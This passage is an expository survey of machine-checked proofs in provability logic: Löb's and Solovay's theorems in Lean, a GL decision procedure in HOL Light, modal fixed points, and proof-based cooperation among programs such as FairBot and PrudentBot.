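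A set of pairs can serve as a function, and a list of length l is a function whose domain is {0, …, l − 1}. This encoding of lists replaces O'Connor's β-function. It depends on exponentiation because the set {x} is the number 2ˣ. IΣ₁ proves that 2ˣ exists for every x.

### Formulas and proofs as fixed points

The usual definition of a formula is recursive. Atomic formulas are formulas, and if p and q are formulas, so are p ∧ q, p ∨ q, ∀x p and ∃x p. Saitou and Noguchi express such a definition as an operator Φ on collections of elements of V. For any collection C, Φ(C) contains the codes of all atomic formulas and of everything built in one step from members of C. The collection of all formulas is a fixed point of Φ, meaning that Φ leaves it unchanged.

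They prove a general theorem that produces such fixed points, an arithmetical version of the Knaster–Tarski theorem. It has three conditions:

- **Definability.** When C is a finite set coded by a number c, a Δ₁ formula expresses that x is in Φ(C). (A Δ₁ property is one for which both the property and its negation have Σ₁ definitions.)
- **Monotonicity.** If C is contained in C′, then Φ(C) is contained in Φ(C′).
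- **Finiteness.** If x is in Φ(C), then x is already in Φ of the part of C below some bound.

The result is a fixed point with a Σ₁ definition. For formulas, a stronger version of the finiteness condition holds. The code of a formula is larger than the codes of its parts, so whether x belongs to Φ(C) depends only on members of C smaller than x. In that case the fixed point is Δ₁, and it comes with a principle of structural induction. To prove a Σ₁ or Π₁ property of all formulas in V, one checks that each building step preserves it. (Π₁ properties are the negations of Σ₁ ones.)

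The Lean code splits the definition into two parts. Simplified by leaving out parameters, they are:

```lean
structure Blueprint where
  core : Δ₁.Semisentence 2        -- a formula about x and c

structure Construction (φ : Blueprint) where
  Φ : Set V → V → Prop            -- Φ C x means x is in Φ(C)
  defined : Δ₁.Defined (fun v ↦ Φ {z | z ∈ v 1} (v 0)) φ.core
  monotone : C ⊆ C' → Φ C x → Φ C' x
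```

A `Blueprint` is a piece of syntax that doesn't mention any model. A `Construction` is an operator on a particular model V, with proofs that the blueprint defines it there and that it is monotone. The split is necessary because the second incompleteness theorem is about a single sentence, Con_T, which expresses that the theory T is consistent. If the definition of "formula" or "proof" varied from model to model, there would be no such sentence.

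Saitou and Noguchi use this machinery for terms, formulas and proofs. For every theory T whose axioms have a Δ₁ definition, this gives a Δ₁ relation `Proof T d φ`, meaning "d is a proof of φ in T". `Provable T φ` then means that some d in V satisfies `Proof T d φ`. This is the Σ₁ predicate that the abstract proof of Löb's theorem assumes.

### From the predicate to Löb's theorem

Saitou and Noguchi then prove the derivability conditions. For D1, they show that if T ⊢ φ, then `Provable T ⌜φ⌝` holds in every model V of IΣ₁. D2 is a statement about two elements of V that satisfy `Proof`. For D3, they prove formalized Σ₁-completeness, which says that if a Σ₁ sentence σ is true in V, then `Provable T ⌜σ⌝` holds in V. Taking σ to be the sentence "φ is provable" gives D3. By the completeness theorem, D2 and D3 are then theorems of IΣ₁. D3 also requires T to contain PA⁻, the basic laws of addition,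 multiplication and order, because the proofs of σ are calculations in T.

The diagonal lemma needs a formula for self-substitution, like dg in Bailitis's short proof. IΣ₁ can define substitution by recursion on formulas, and the rest of the construction is essentially the same as in that proof.

With these results, all the hypotheses of the abstract theorem are satisfied. With a pair of brackets added for clarity, the concrete version reads:

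```lean
variable {T : ArithmeticTheory} [T.Δ₁] [IΣ₁ ≼ T]
  {σ : ArithmeticSentence}

theorem löb_theorem :
    T ⊢ (provabilityPred T σ → σ) → T ⊢ σ
```

The theorem no longer assumes the predicate B, its conditions or the `Diagonalization` class. It assumes only that the axioms of T have a Δ₁ definition and that T proves everything IΣ₁ proves. A companion theorem states that IΣ₁ proves the internal version, □(□σ → σ) → □σ, where □ is provability in T. This is stronger than stating that T proves it, because T may have many more axioms than IΣ₁.

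Saitou and Noguchi also prove that PA and IΣ₁ meet these requirements, so Löb's theorem for PA is at grade 1 with no remaining hypotheses. The same holds for the second incompleteness theorem. That theorem also requires T to be consistent, but Lean can prove that PA is consistent because the natural numbers are a model of it. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, since Lean's logic is stronger than PA.

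The proofs of both incompleteness theorems in *Foundation*, Saitou and Noguchi's Lean library, became `sorry`-free on 4 September 2024, before the project contained any AI-generated code. To their knowledge, nobody had previously mechanized both theorems entirely within arithmetic. The library's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, now lists Löb's theorem among its main results.

### What is still missing

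Saitou and Noguchi have mechanized Tarski's theorem that no arithmetical formula is true of exactly the codes of true sentences. Such formulas do exist for sentences of limited complexity, and are called *partial truth predicates*. For example, one Σ₁ formula is true of exactly the codes of true Σ₁ sentences. The Lean development doesn't have partial truth predicates yet.

Many standard theorems depend on partial truth predicates. For example, PA proves that IΣ₁ is consistent, and the usual proof uses a partial truth predicate to show in PA that everything provable in IΣ₁ is true. For the same reason, an agent that reasons in PA can trust a successor that reasons in IΣ₁, even though Löb's theorem prevents it from trusting one that reasons in PA. Saitou and Noguchi have not mechanized PA's proof that IΣ₁ is consistent, the theorem that no finite list of axioms is equivalent to PA, or general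 results about reflection principles, which assert □φ → φ for a whole class of sentences.

A smaller gap concerns recursively enumerable theories, those whose axioms a program can list. Running the program may never show that a given sentence is *not* an axiom, so the axioms need not have a Δ₁ definition. Craig's trick gets around this by replacing the nth axiom on the list with an equivalent sentence that encodes n, such as the axiom repeated n times with "and" in between. To check whether a sentence is one of the new axioms, one counts the repetitions to get n and runs the program until it lists the nth axiom.

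The original theory T and the new theory T′ have the same theorems. The Lean version of the second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent T doesn't prove the consistency of T′, whereas the natural version is about the consistency of T. To get from the Lean version to the natural one, arithmetic itself has to prove that T and T′ have the same theorems. The fact that they do isn't enough, because two formulas can be true of the same sentences and still behave differently inside arithmetic, as Rosser's predicate illustrates. Saitou and Noguchi have not carried out Craig's trick inside arithmetic. PA and the other familiar theories don't need it, because their axioms already have Δ₁ definitions.

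The concrete theorems also don't cover set theory yet, because they are about theories in the language of arithmetic and the set theory ZFC has a different language. Saitou and Noguchi expect to cover it by mechanizing a translation of PA into set theory, so they wouldn't have to repeat the whole construction there.

### Proofs below a given size

A program that searches for proofs has to stop at some point, but the predicate □ allows proofs of any size. Saitou and Noguchi therefore also define a restricted predicate. For a function f with a Σ₁ definition and a number e, it expresses that φ has a proof in T whose code is less than f(e).

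The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G equivalent to "G has no proof with code less than f(e)". Gödel's original sentence has no such bound, and a consistent T cannot prove it. Saitou and Noguchi prove that if T contains IΣ₁, has a Δ₁ definition and is Σ₁-sound (every Σ₁ sentence it proves is true), then G is true, T proves G, and every proof of G in T has a code of at least f(e).

If G had a proof with code below f(e), T could confirm this by calculation and would then prove ¬G as well as G, which is impossible because T is consistent. So G has no such proof, and G is true. Only finitely many numbers lie below f(e), so T can prove G by checking them one by one. This proof is very long, as the theorem requires.

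One of their examples for f starts with x and replaces the current number n by 2ⁿ, x times. For x = 3 the sequence is 3, 8, 256, 2²⁵⁶. In their coding, a proof with n characters has a code of roughly 2ⁿ. If e is a billion, T proves G, but nobody could write down or read a proof.

The same development includes a related result, the speed-up theorem of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski, which shows how much shorter proofs can become when a theory gains an axiom. Let σ be any sentence that T doesn't prove. For every computable function f, some theorem π of T has a proof in T + σ with code m, while every proof of π in T has a code greater than f(m). If f is exponential, for example, the smallest code of a proof of π in T + σ is less than the logarithm of the smallest code in T.

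Saitou and Noguchi describe these results as a first step towards the study of feasible proofs. A version of Löb's theorem for programs with a search limit would also need counterparts of D1 to D3 that include bounds on proof size. For example, one would need to bound the size of the smallest proof of χ, given bounds on the sizes of proofs of φ → χ and φ. The theorem about G doesn't give such a bound, since it concerns a single sentence for each choice of f and e.

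## Provability logic and modal fixed points

Once a theory has a provability predicate that satisfies D1 to D3, many arguments about it, like the derivation of Löb's theorem, no longer involve codes or numbers. Provability logic formalizes these arguments, using formulas built from the connectives, □, and letters such as p and q that stand for arbitrary sentences. Although no program can decide which sentences PA proves (Saitou and Noguchi also mechanized this result), a program can decide which formulas are theorems of provability logic. Researchers in agent foundations use this to compute how programs like FairBot play against each other.

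### The logic GL

The standard provability logic is GL, named after Gödel and Löb. It has three kinds of axioms:

- all propositional tautologies
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □(□A → A) → □A

GL's two rules are modus ponens and necessitation, which lets us infer □A once A is a theorem. Necessitation corresponds to D1, the second axiom to D2, and the third axiom to the formalized Löb's theorem.

GL does not need a separate axiom for D3 because it proves □A → □□A. Let B be A ∧ □A. Since □B implies □A, A implies □B → B. By necessitation and the second axiom, □A therefore implies □(□B → B). By Löb's axiom, this implies □B, which implies □□A. Saitou and Noguchi call this proof a tedious puzzle and instead add □A → □□A as an axiom in Lean.

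GL does not contain □A → A. If it did, necessitation would give □(□⊥ → ⊥), Löb's axiom would give □⊥, and □⊥ → ⊥ would then give a contradiction.

### Models and ranks

A model of GL is a finite set of "worlds" with an ordering ≺. No world comes before itself, and if u ≺ v and v ≺ w then u ≺ w. The model also specifies the worlds at which each letter is true. The connectives work as usual at each world, and □A is true at w exactly when A is true at every world after w. If no world comes after w, □A is true at w for every A, even ⊥.

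Löb's axiom holds in these models because every chain of worlds ends. Suppose □A is false at w. Then A is false at some world after w, and we can choose such a world v so that A is true at every world after v. At v, □A is true and A is false, so □A → A is false. Hence □(□A → A) is false at w.

The other axioms and the rules are easy to check, so every theorem of GL is true at every world of every model. Krister Segerberg proved the converse in 1971: if GL does not prove A, then A is false somewhere in a finite model. This makes GL decidable, since one can search through models of bounded size. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, the search needs memory only polynomial in the length of the formula.

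Formulas without letters, such as ¬□⊥, are much easier. The *rank* of a world is the number of steps in the longest chain that starts there, so a world with nothing after it has rank 0. The worlds after a world of rank n all have lower ranks, and every lower rank occurs among them. Therefore □A is true at rank n exactly when A is true at all ranks below n. The truth of a formula without letters depends only on the rank, and we can compute it starting from rank 0:

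| Formula | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| □□⊥ | true | true | false | false |
| ¬□⊥ | false | true | true | true |
| □¬□⊥ | true | false | false | false |

If a formula has boxes nested at most d deep, its value stays the same from rank d onwards, so a finite table is enough. GL proves the formula if and only if every entry in its row is "true". The first and last rows agree, so GL proves □¬□⊥ ↔ □⊥. In arithmetic, this means PA proves its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

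### Solving self-referential equations

The diagonal lemma provides a sentence equivalent to some statement about its own provability. In modal terms, such a sentence solves an equation p ↔ A(p). Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that these equations have solutions without self-reference. Their *fixed point theorem* is as follows.

Suppose every occurrence of p in A(p) lies inside a □. Then there is a formula D, containing only letters of A other than p, such that GL ⊢ D ↔ A(D). If E is any other formula with GL ⊢ E ↔ A(E), then GL ⊢ D ↔ E.

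Without the condition on p, both parts can fail. The equation p ↔ ¬p has no solution, and every formula solves p ↔ p.

When p is the only letter, we can use ranks to see why the theorem holds. Since p occurs only inside boxes, the value of A(p) at a given rank depends only on the values of p at lower ranks. The equation therefore determines the value of p at rank 0, then at rank 1, and so on.

Gödel's equation is p ↔ ¬□p. At rank 0, □p is true because there are no later worlds, so p is false. Every world of higher rank has a world of rank 0 after it, where p is false. So at the higher ranks □p is false and p is true. This pattern, false at rank 0 and true at every higher rank, is the row for ¬□⊥ in the table above. Gödel's sentence is therefore equivalent to the consistency of PA.

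In 1952, Leon Henkin asked whether PA proves the sentence that asserts its own provability, p ↔ □p. At rank 0, □p is true, so p is true. At each higher rank, p is true at all lower ranks, so □p and p are true again. The solution is ⊤, so PA proves Henkin's sentence. Löb found this answer in 1955, using what is now called Löb's theorem.

Two variations work the same way:

| Equation | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Solution |
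|---|---|---|---|---|
| p ↔ ¬□p | false | true | true | ¬□⊥ |
| p ↔ □p | true | true | true | ⊤ |
| p ↔ □¬p | true | false | false | □⊥ |
| p ↔ ¬□¬p | false | false | false | ⊥ |

The last row has a surprising consequence. PA refutes the sentence "PA does not refute this sentence".

Ranks are not enough when A contains other letters, because two worlds of the same rank can differ on q. Several algorithms handle the general case. One writes A(p) as a combination of boxed formulas □B₁(p), …, □Bₖ(p). For each i, it replaces □Bᵢ(p) by ⊤ and solves the new equation, which has one fewer boxed formula, to get a solution Dᵢ. It then substitutes D₁ for p in □B₁(p), D₂ for p in □B₂(p), and so on. The result is D.

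The sentence ψ in the proof of Löb's theorem satisfies p ↔ (□p → q), where p stands for ψ and q for φ. The only boxed formula is □p. Replacing it with ⊤ gives ⊤ → q, which simplifies to q, so D₁ is q and the solution is □q → q. The self-referential ψ is therefore equivalent to the plain sentence □φ → φ.

That last step relies on a slightly stronger form of uniqueness, because the first version compares only modal formulas and the step involves an arithmetical sentence ψ. Let e be the formula p ↔ A(p). Then GL proves e ∧ □e → (p ↔ D). If PA proves the equivalence e for ψ, then by D1 it also proves that this equivalence is provable, and so it proves that ψ is equivalent to D.

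### A decision procedure in HOL Light

*Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light* (Maggesi and Perini Brogi, 2022) proves Segerberg's theorem in HOL Light and uses it to build a working theorem prover for GL.

The usual way to prove such a completeness theorem uses infinite consistent sets of formulas as worlds. This fails for GL. Write ◇A for ¬□¬A, which is true at w when A is true at some later world. Consider the infinite set

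◇p₀, □(p₀ → ◇p₁), □(p₁ → ◇p₂), …

Every finite part of it is true at some world of some model. But the whole set would require a chain of worlds that never ends. Maggesi and Perini Brogi avoid the problem by fixing the unprovable formula A and using finite lists as worlds. Each list is consistent and contains, for every subformula of A, either that subformula or its negation. A list x comes after a list w if two conditions hold:

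- Whenever □B is in w, both B and □B are in x.
- Some □E is in x while ¬□E is in w.

The second condition prevents a list from coming after itself.

Their first attempt at automation used the completeness theorem to turn provability into a question about models, then gave that question to HOL Light's general-purpose prover. It proved some simple formulas but failed on □(□⊥ → ⊥) → □⊥, an instance of Löb's axiom. The version that works, `GL_RULE`, follows a proof system by Sara Negri in which each formula is labeled with the world where it is supposed to hold. To prove □A at w, the procedure introduces a new world y after w and tries to prove A at y, with □A at y as an extra assumption. This assumption is legitimate for the same reason Löb's axiom holds. If A fails at any world after w, then it fails at one where A holds at every later world, so □A is true there.

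Maggesi and Perini Brogi tested it on 56 lemmas that they had already derived from the axioms, often with difficulty. `GL_RULE` proved all of them in about 3.5 seconds. It also proves, in a few seconds, that PA neither proves nor refutes Gödel's sentence as long as PA does not prove its own inconsistency:

□(p ↔ ¬□p) ∧ ¬□□⊥ → ¬□p ∧ ¬□¬p.

When the search fails, the procedure prints the information needed to build a countermodel. For example, □(□p ∨ □¬p) → (□p ∨ □¬p) is false at a world followed by two worlds of rank 0, with p true at one and false at the other.

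When the prover succeeds, it produces a HOL Light theorem that the kernel has checked, but the guarantee for a failed search depends on a correct implementation and on Negri's pen-and-paper proof that the search always terminates and yields a countermodel. Checking the countermodels was still future work. Saitou and Noguchi mechanized the same proof system in Lean and proved termination there, but they consider the HOL Light prover more practical. Lean users cannot run the Lean version as a tactic.

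`GL_RULE` can check a proposed solution D to a fixed point equation when given D ↔ A(D) as input, so it is safe to compute D with an unverified program. `GL_RULE` does not find D itself. If the check succeeds, the uniqueness clause guarantees that every other solution is equivalent to D.

### Interpolation and the fixed point theorem

The mechanized proofs of the fixed point theorem are closely connected to *Craig interpolation*, another property of GL. If GL proves A → B, then there is a formula C, containing only letters that A and B share, such that GL proves A → C and C → B.

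Interpolation yields fixed points as follows. Let e(p) be the conjunction of p ↔ A(p) and its boxed version, and let q be a letter that does not occur in A. By uniqueness, GL proves

(e(p) ∧ p) → (e(q) → q).

The left side does not contain q and the right side does not contain p, so the interpolant C contains neither. GL then proves e(p) ∧ p → C. It also proves C → (e(q) → q), and renaming q to p gives C → (e(p) → p). Together, the first and last of these implications give e(p) → (p ↔ C). In any model, we can choose the values of p rank by rank so that the equation holds everywhere. C then has the same value as p at every world, so C solves the equation.

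Interpolants can be read off proofs in a sequent calculus, a system whose rules break a formula into its parts. Such a calculus may also have a *cut* rule, which lets a proof use an intermediate formula that does not occur in the conclusion, much as mathematicians use lemmas. Interpolation is easier without this rule. Logicians had long debated whether the standard algorithm for removing cuts from GL proofs always terminates. Goré, Ramanayake and Shillito mechanized a termination argument in Rocq in 2021. Saitou and Noguchi's Lean proof of cut elimination uses models instead, and shows that a proof without cuts exists but gives no algorithm for finding one.

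Another Rocq development, by Férée and colleagues, concerns *uniform interpolation*, in which C depends only on A and on which letters C may contain, so the same C works for every suitable B. According to Saitou and Noguchi, Férée and colleagues found and corrected an error in the published proof on which they based this work.

*Proofs as Coalgebras*, Gignoux's 2026 master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, proves Craig interpolation for GL in Lean, using proofs that may have infinite branches. The accompanying code, *Craig Interpolation for GL via Coalgebraic Proofs in Lean 4*, has no `sorry`. As a supporting lemma, it includes the fixed point theorem for formulas of the form □B(p) and ◇B(p), using a construction by Lisa Reidhaar-Olson. For □B(p), the algorithm described above gives the explicit solution □B(⊤). Saitou and Noguchi report that Gignoux verifies the fixed point equivalence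 by an argument about models, and that the interpolants come from a function that Lean cannot execute.

Saitou and Noguchi have mechanized the full theorem as `LogicGL.fixpointTheorem`. Its hypotheses are that p occurs in A only inside boxes, and that a spare letter q, which the construction uses as a placeholder, differs from p and does not occur in A. The conclusion includes the restriction on the letters of D and the uniqueness clause, but it states uniqueness only for modal formulas E. Applying uniqueness to a sentence from the diagonal lemma also requires the stronger form.

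The theorem states only that D exists, but its proof allows Lean to compute D from a derivation in the sequent calculus. Someone has to enter that derivation by hand, because there is no automatic search for one. If a proof that GL contains the relevant formula uses models instead, there is no derivation from which to compute D. So there is a mechanized proof that every equation of this kind has a solution, but these developments do not include a verified program that takes any such equation and returns the solution.

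### Solovay's theorem

Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that every law about □ that PA can prove follows from GL's axioms.

A *realization* f assigns an arithmetical sentence to each letter. It extends to all formulas by leaving the connectives unchanged and translating □ as the provability predicate of PA. Solovay's theorem is:

GL ⊢ A if and only if PA ⊢ f(A) for every realization f.

The left-to-right direction follows from D1, D2 and the formalized Löb's theorem. For the other direction, suppose GL does not prove A. Then A is false at the root of some finite model whose worlds form a tree. Number the worlds 1, …, n, with 1 as the root, and add a world 0 before all of them.

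Solovay described this tree in arithmetic. He defined a function h that starts at world 0 and goes through the numbers k = 0, 1, 2, …. If k codes a proof in PA that h does not end up at world j, and j comes after the current world, then h moves to j. Otherwise it stays where it is. The definition of h refers to h itself, which the diagonal lemma makes possible. Since h only moves forward and there are finitely many worlds, it eventually stops moving. Let Sⱼ be the sentence "h ends up at world j".

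PA proves two facts about these sentences:

- **If i ≺ j, then Sᵢ → ¬□¬Sⱼ.** Every theorem of PA has infinitely many proofs. If PA proved ¬Sⱼ, then h would sooner or later reach a proof of it while at i, and would move on to j.
- **If i is not 0, then Sᵢ implies that PA proves "h stops at some world after i".** PA can verify that h reached i, so it proves that h stops at i or later. And h moved to i only because PA had proved ¬Sᵢ.

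Let f(p) be the sentence "h stops at a world where p is true". The two facts make □ behave in PA as it does in the tree. For every formula B and every world i other than 0, PA proves Sᵢ → f(B) if B is true at i, and Sᵢ → ¬f(B) if B is false there. In particular, PA proves S₁ → ¬f(A). If PA also proved f(A), it would prove ¬S₁.

But h never leaves world 0. If it stopped at some other world i, PA would have proved the false sentence ¬Sᵢ. So S₀ is true, and by the first fact PA does not prove ¬S₁. Therefore PA does not prove f(A).

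Solovay's theorem converts countermodels into unprovable sentences. For example, □p ∨ □¬p is false at the first world of the three-world model described earlier, so there is a sentence σ for which PA does not prove □σ ∨ □¬σ. PA therefore neither proves nor refutes σ, since by D1 a proof of σ would give a proof of □σ, and likewise for ¬σ.

### Solovay's theorem in Lean

Saitou and Noguchi's proof of Solovay's theorem became `sorry`-free on 6 April 2025, seven months after their incompleteness theorems. To their knowledge, nobody had mechanized it before. The statement for PA is short:

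```lean
theorem LogicGL.eq_provabilityLogic_peano_arithmetic :
    @LogicGL α = PA.provabilityLogic
```

Here `PA.provabilityLogic` is the set of modal formulas A such that PA proves f(A) for every f. The proof uses the provability predicate constructed inside arithmetic, so this is a grade 1 result. It had to add to the earlier work a completeness theorem for models with a first world, since completeness for arbitrary finite models is not enough. It also needed a more general diagonal lemma, including a version that produces several sentences that refer to one another.

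Lean also has a proof of the theorem for every Σ₁-sound theory that contains IΣ₁ and has a Δ₁ definition. All these theories have the same provability logic, GL, so the same modal principles of provability hold for an agent that reasons in IΣ₁ as for one that reasons in PA, although PA is much stronger.

The provability logic of a theory that is not Σ₁-sound can differ from GL. The formula □ⁿ⊥ is ⊥ with n boxes in front. The *height* of a theory T is the smallest n for which T proves □ⁿ⊥, or infinity if there is no such n. The theory "PA plus the claim that PA is inconsistent" is consistent, by the second incompleteness theorem, but it proves its own inconsistency, so its height is 1. Saitou and Noguchi proved, following Albert Visser, that the provability logic of a theory of height n is GL with □ⁿ⊥ as an extra axiom. At infinite height, it is GL.

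Solovay's second theorem, also proved in Lean, describes the formulas whose realizations are all *true*, whether or not PA can prove them. They form a logic S, which adds □A → A to the theorems of GL and drops the necessitation rule. S contains A exactly when GL proves that the implications □B → B, for every □B that occurs in A, together imply A. A decision procedure for GL, such as `GL_RULE`, can therefore also decide S.

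### The classification theorem

A provability logic can also describe what a theory U proves about provability in a different theory T. Lev Beklemishev completed the classification of these logics, after work by Artemov, Visser, Japaridze and others. Saitou and Noguchi mechanized the result for any arithmetical theory U, assuming that T has a Δ₁ definition and contains IΣ₁.

The simplest case takes U to be the set of all true sentences. Four things can then happen:

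| Theory T | True principles about provability in T |
|---|---|
| Everything T proves is true | S |
| T is Σ₁-sound but proves something false | GL with ¬□⊥ and □(□A ∨ □B) → (□A ∨ □B), a logic called D |
| T is not Σ₁-sound and has infinite height | GL with □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥ for every n |
| T has finite height n | GL with the negation of □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥ for that n |

As with S, necessitation does not apply to the added principles. The formula □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥ in the last two rows is false at rank n and true at every other rank.

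For arbitrary U, the classification depends on the *trace* of the logic. The trace contains n if some model has a first world of rank n at which some formula in the logic is false. A trace that leaves out infinitely many numbers determines the logic, while one that leaves out only finitely many allows at most four logics.

Unlike the proof of Solovay's theorem, this part of the library relied on AI. The human author chose the overall strategy, wrote the formal statements and suggested methods, and Claude wrote the proofs. Most of the work, including a reorganization of the whole provability-logic library, took about three weeks.

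### What still rests on `sorry`

The library has incomplete proofs of two results, but the classification theorem depends on neither. One is that D is the logic of what T proves about its own provability when one adds □σ → σ as an axiom for every Σ₁ sentence σ. The usual proof shows that no consistent extension of T by finitely or computably many sentences of a certain complexity can replace such axioms. That step requires partial truth predicates, which the library does not yet have.

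The second is *uniform arithmetical completeness*. In Solovay's theorem, the realization f depends on the formula A, since each unprovable formula has its own tree. The uniform version provides a single realization f such that, for every formula A, T proves f(A) exactly when GL proves A. Both results have Lean statements but no complete proof, so they are grade 3.

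## Programs that cooperate by proving things about each other

In the prisoner's dilemma that FairBot plays, two programs each receive the other's source code and then output C (cooperate) or D (defect). In a typical version, two cooperators get one year in prison each and two defectors get two years each. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other gets three years. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

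In the 1980s, Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of it form a cooperative equilibrium. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call this program CliqueBot. They object that it is brittle, because two CliqueBots that differ only in how they code formulas as numbers defect against each other. Simulating the opponent doesn't help, because two programs that simulate each other never finish. Barasz and colleagues instead study programs that look for a proof of what the opponent will do.

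### The players as modal formulas

To set aside questions of running time, Barasz and colleagues replace programs with formulas of PA. An agent X is a formula with one free variable, and X(Y) is the sentence that results from putting the code of Y in place of the variable. X cooperates with Y if X(Y) is true and defects if it is false. Their four main agents are:

| Agent | Definition |
|---|---|
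| CooperateBot | CB(X) ↔ ⊤ |
| DefectBot | DB(X) ↔ ⊥ |
| FairBot | FB(X) ↔ □X(FB) |
| PrudentBot | PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB)) |

FairBot cooperates with an opponent exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. This definition refers to FairBot itself, which the diagonal lemma allows. No opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates, because everything PA proves is true.

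FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, although it would do better to defect. To prevent this, PrudentBot also checks how the opponent treats DefectBot. It cooperates only if the opponent's defection against DefectBot is provable in PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, a theory Barasz and colleagues call PA+1. They defend defecting against CooperateBot with the facetious example of a cold virus, which "cooperates" by not making its host sicker, though nobody would infect their friends to return the favor.

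All four are *modal agents*. An agent X is modal if there are simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ and a modal formula φ, with every letter inside a box, such that for every agent Z, PA proves

X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)).

For FairBot, φ(p) is □p, and the definition uses no simpler agents. PrudentBot's definition uses one, DefectBot. CliqueBot is not modal, because it defects against a rewritten copy of itself, whereas a modal agent treats two opponents alike if PA proves that they always act alike.

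### Four matches

Each match gives a set of equations, which we can solve rank by rank as in the previous section, starting at rank 0, where every boxed formula is true. If an agent's sentence is true at every rank, PA proves that the agent cooperates. The sentence's truth value stops changing at some rank, and that final value gives the agent's actual move, because each of □⊥, □□⊥ and so on is false both in reality and at every sufficiently high rank.

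When FairBot plays against FairBot, let a be the sentence "the first player cooperates" and b the sentence "the second player cooperates". The equations are a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a. Both sentences are true at rank 0. At rank 1 each is true because the other was true at rank 0, and the same holds at every later rank. Both players therefore cooperate, and PA proves that they do.

When FairBot plays DefectBot, DefectBot's sentence is ⊥, so FairBot's sentence a satisfies a ↔ □⊥. □⊥ is true at rank 0 and false at every higher rank. FairBot therefore defects, but PA can't prove that it does, because that would mean proving ¬□⊥, the consistency of PA.

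**PrudentBot against FairBot.** Let p be PB(FB) and f be FB(PB). PrudentBot's second condition concerns FairBot's move against DefectBot, which we just found to be □⊥. The condition becomes □(¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥), which is true at every rank. This leaves p ↔ □f and f ↔ □p, the same equations as for two FairBots, so both players cooperate.

**PrudentBot against CooperateBot.** The first condition is □⊤, which always holds. The second is □(¬□⊥ → ¬⊤), which simplifies to □□⊥. So p is true at ranks 0 and 1 and false from rank 2 onwards. PrudentBot defects, and CooperateBot cooperates.

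| Match | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot, against FairBot | true | true | true | true | ⊤ |
| FairBot, against DefectBot | true | false | false | false | □⊥ |
| PrudentBot, against FairBot | true | true | true | true | ⊤ |
| PrudentBot, against CooperateBot | true | true | false | false | □□⊥ |

The match with FairBot also shows why PrudentBot needs PA+1. If PrudentBot's second condition were simply □¬X(DB), then against FairBot it would be □¬□⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥ and false from rank 1 onwards. PrudentBot would therefore defect against FairBot, and against itself for the same reason.

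### What has been checked by machine

Barasz and colleagues report that they also checked their results with a Haskell program that two of them wrote. The program computes the outcomes of matches between modal agents. The check is useful evidence, but it isn't a machine-checked proof, since nothing verifies that the program implements GL correctly.

Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein's Agda paper, *Löb's Theorem*, contains checked proofs about these players. It defines a type `Bot` of programs that take their own source code and the opponent's, and return a proposition that is true exactly when the program cooperates. Agda checks that DefectBot never cooperates and that CooperateBot always does, both of which follow immediately from the definitions. The paper also defines FairBot as a `Bot` but leaves the proof that it cooperates with itself as an exercise.

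An appendix proves mutual cooperation in a simpler language, which has no general type of bots:

```agda
fb-fb-cooperate' : ∀ {A B}
  → □ (`□' A `→' B)
  → □ (`□' B `→' A)
  → □ (A `×' B)
```

Here A and B stand for "the first player cooperates" and "the second player cooperates". If the language proves □A → B and □B → A, then it proves both A and B. By D3, □A implies □□A. Applying □A → B inside the box then gives □B, and □B → A gives A. So the language proves □A → A, and Löb's theorem gives A. The proof of B is symmetrical.

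This is a grade 2 result, like the paper's versions of Löb's theorem, and it takes Löb's axiom as a primitive. The theorem applies to any two propositions that satisfy its hypotheses, and the paper doesn't connect it to the `Bot` version of FairBot or mention PrudentBot.

### From provability logic to theorems about agents

The outcome of a single match follows almost at once from results that Saitou and Noguchi have mechanized. For two FairBots, GL proves

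(a ↔ □b) ∧ □(a ↔ □b) ∧ (b ↔ □a) ∧ □(b ↔ □a) → a ∧ b.

A decision procedure such as `GL_RULE` can check formulas of this kind. By the easy direction of Solovay's theorem, PA proves the formula for any two arithmetical sentences a and b. The diagonal lemma for several sentences gives a pair for which PA proves the two equations, and by D1 it also proves their boxed versions. So PA proves a ∧ b. The other three matches work the same way.

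A machine-checked proof of a theorem about all modal agents also needs a definition of the type of modal agents, in which each agent consists of a modal formula and a list of simpler agents. The proof must then show that each agent corresponds to an arithmetical formula that satisfies the agent's equation against every opponent. This requires a diagonal lemma that produces a formula with a free variable, and a proof inside arithmetic about substituting one agent's code into another.

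The two players' equations also refer to each other, but the fixed point theorem solves one equation at a time. Barasz and colleagues therefore substitute one player's equation into the other's. For two FairBots this gives a ↔ □□a, whose solution is ⊤. In general, they first solve the matches with the simpler agents and insert those solutions. They then need the stronger form of uniqueness to show that X(Y) is equivalent to the modal solution. The Lean theorem does not include this stronger form, which has a short proof using models.

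These pieces make some general theorems easy to prove. For example, Barasz and colleagues prove that an agent can't tell FairBot from CooperateBot without consulting a third agent, as PrudentBot does with DefectBot. Suppose X consults no third agent and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with X, so the formula for X gets provably equivalent inputs from FairBot and CooperateBot. PA therefore proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot too.

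Another of their claims shows what mechanization could add. It concerns a family of slow-moving agents:

WaitFairBot_K(X) ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → X(WaitFairBot_K)).

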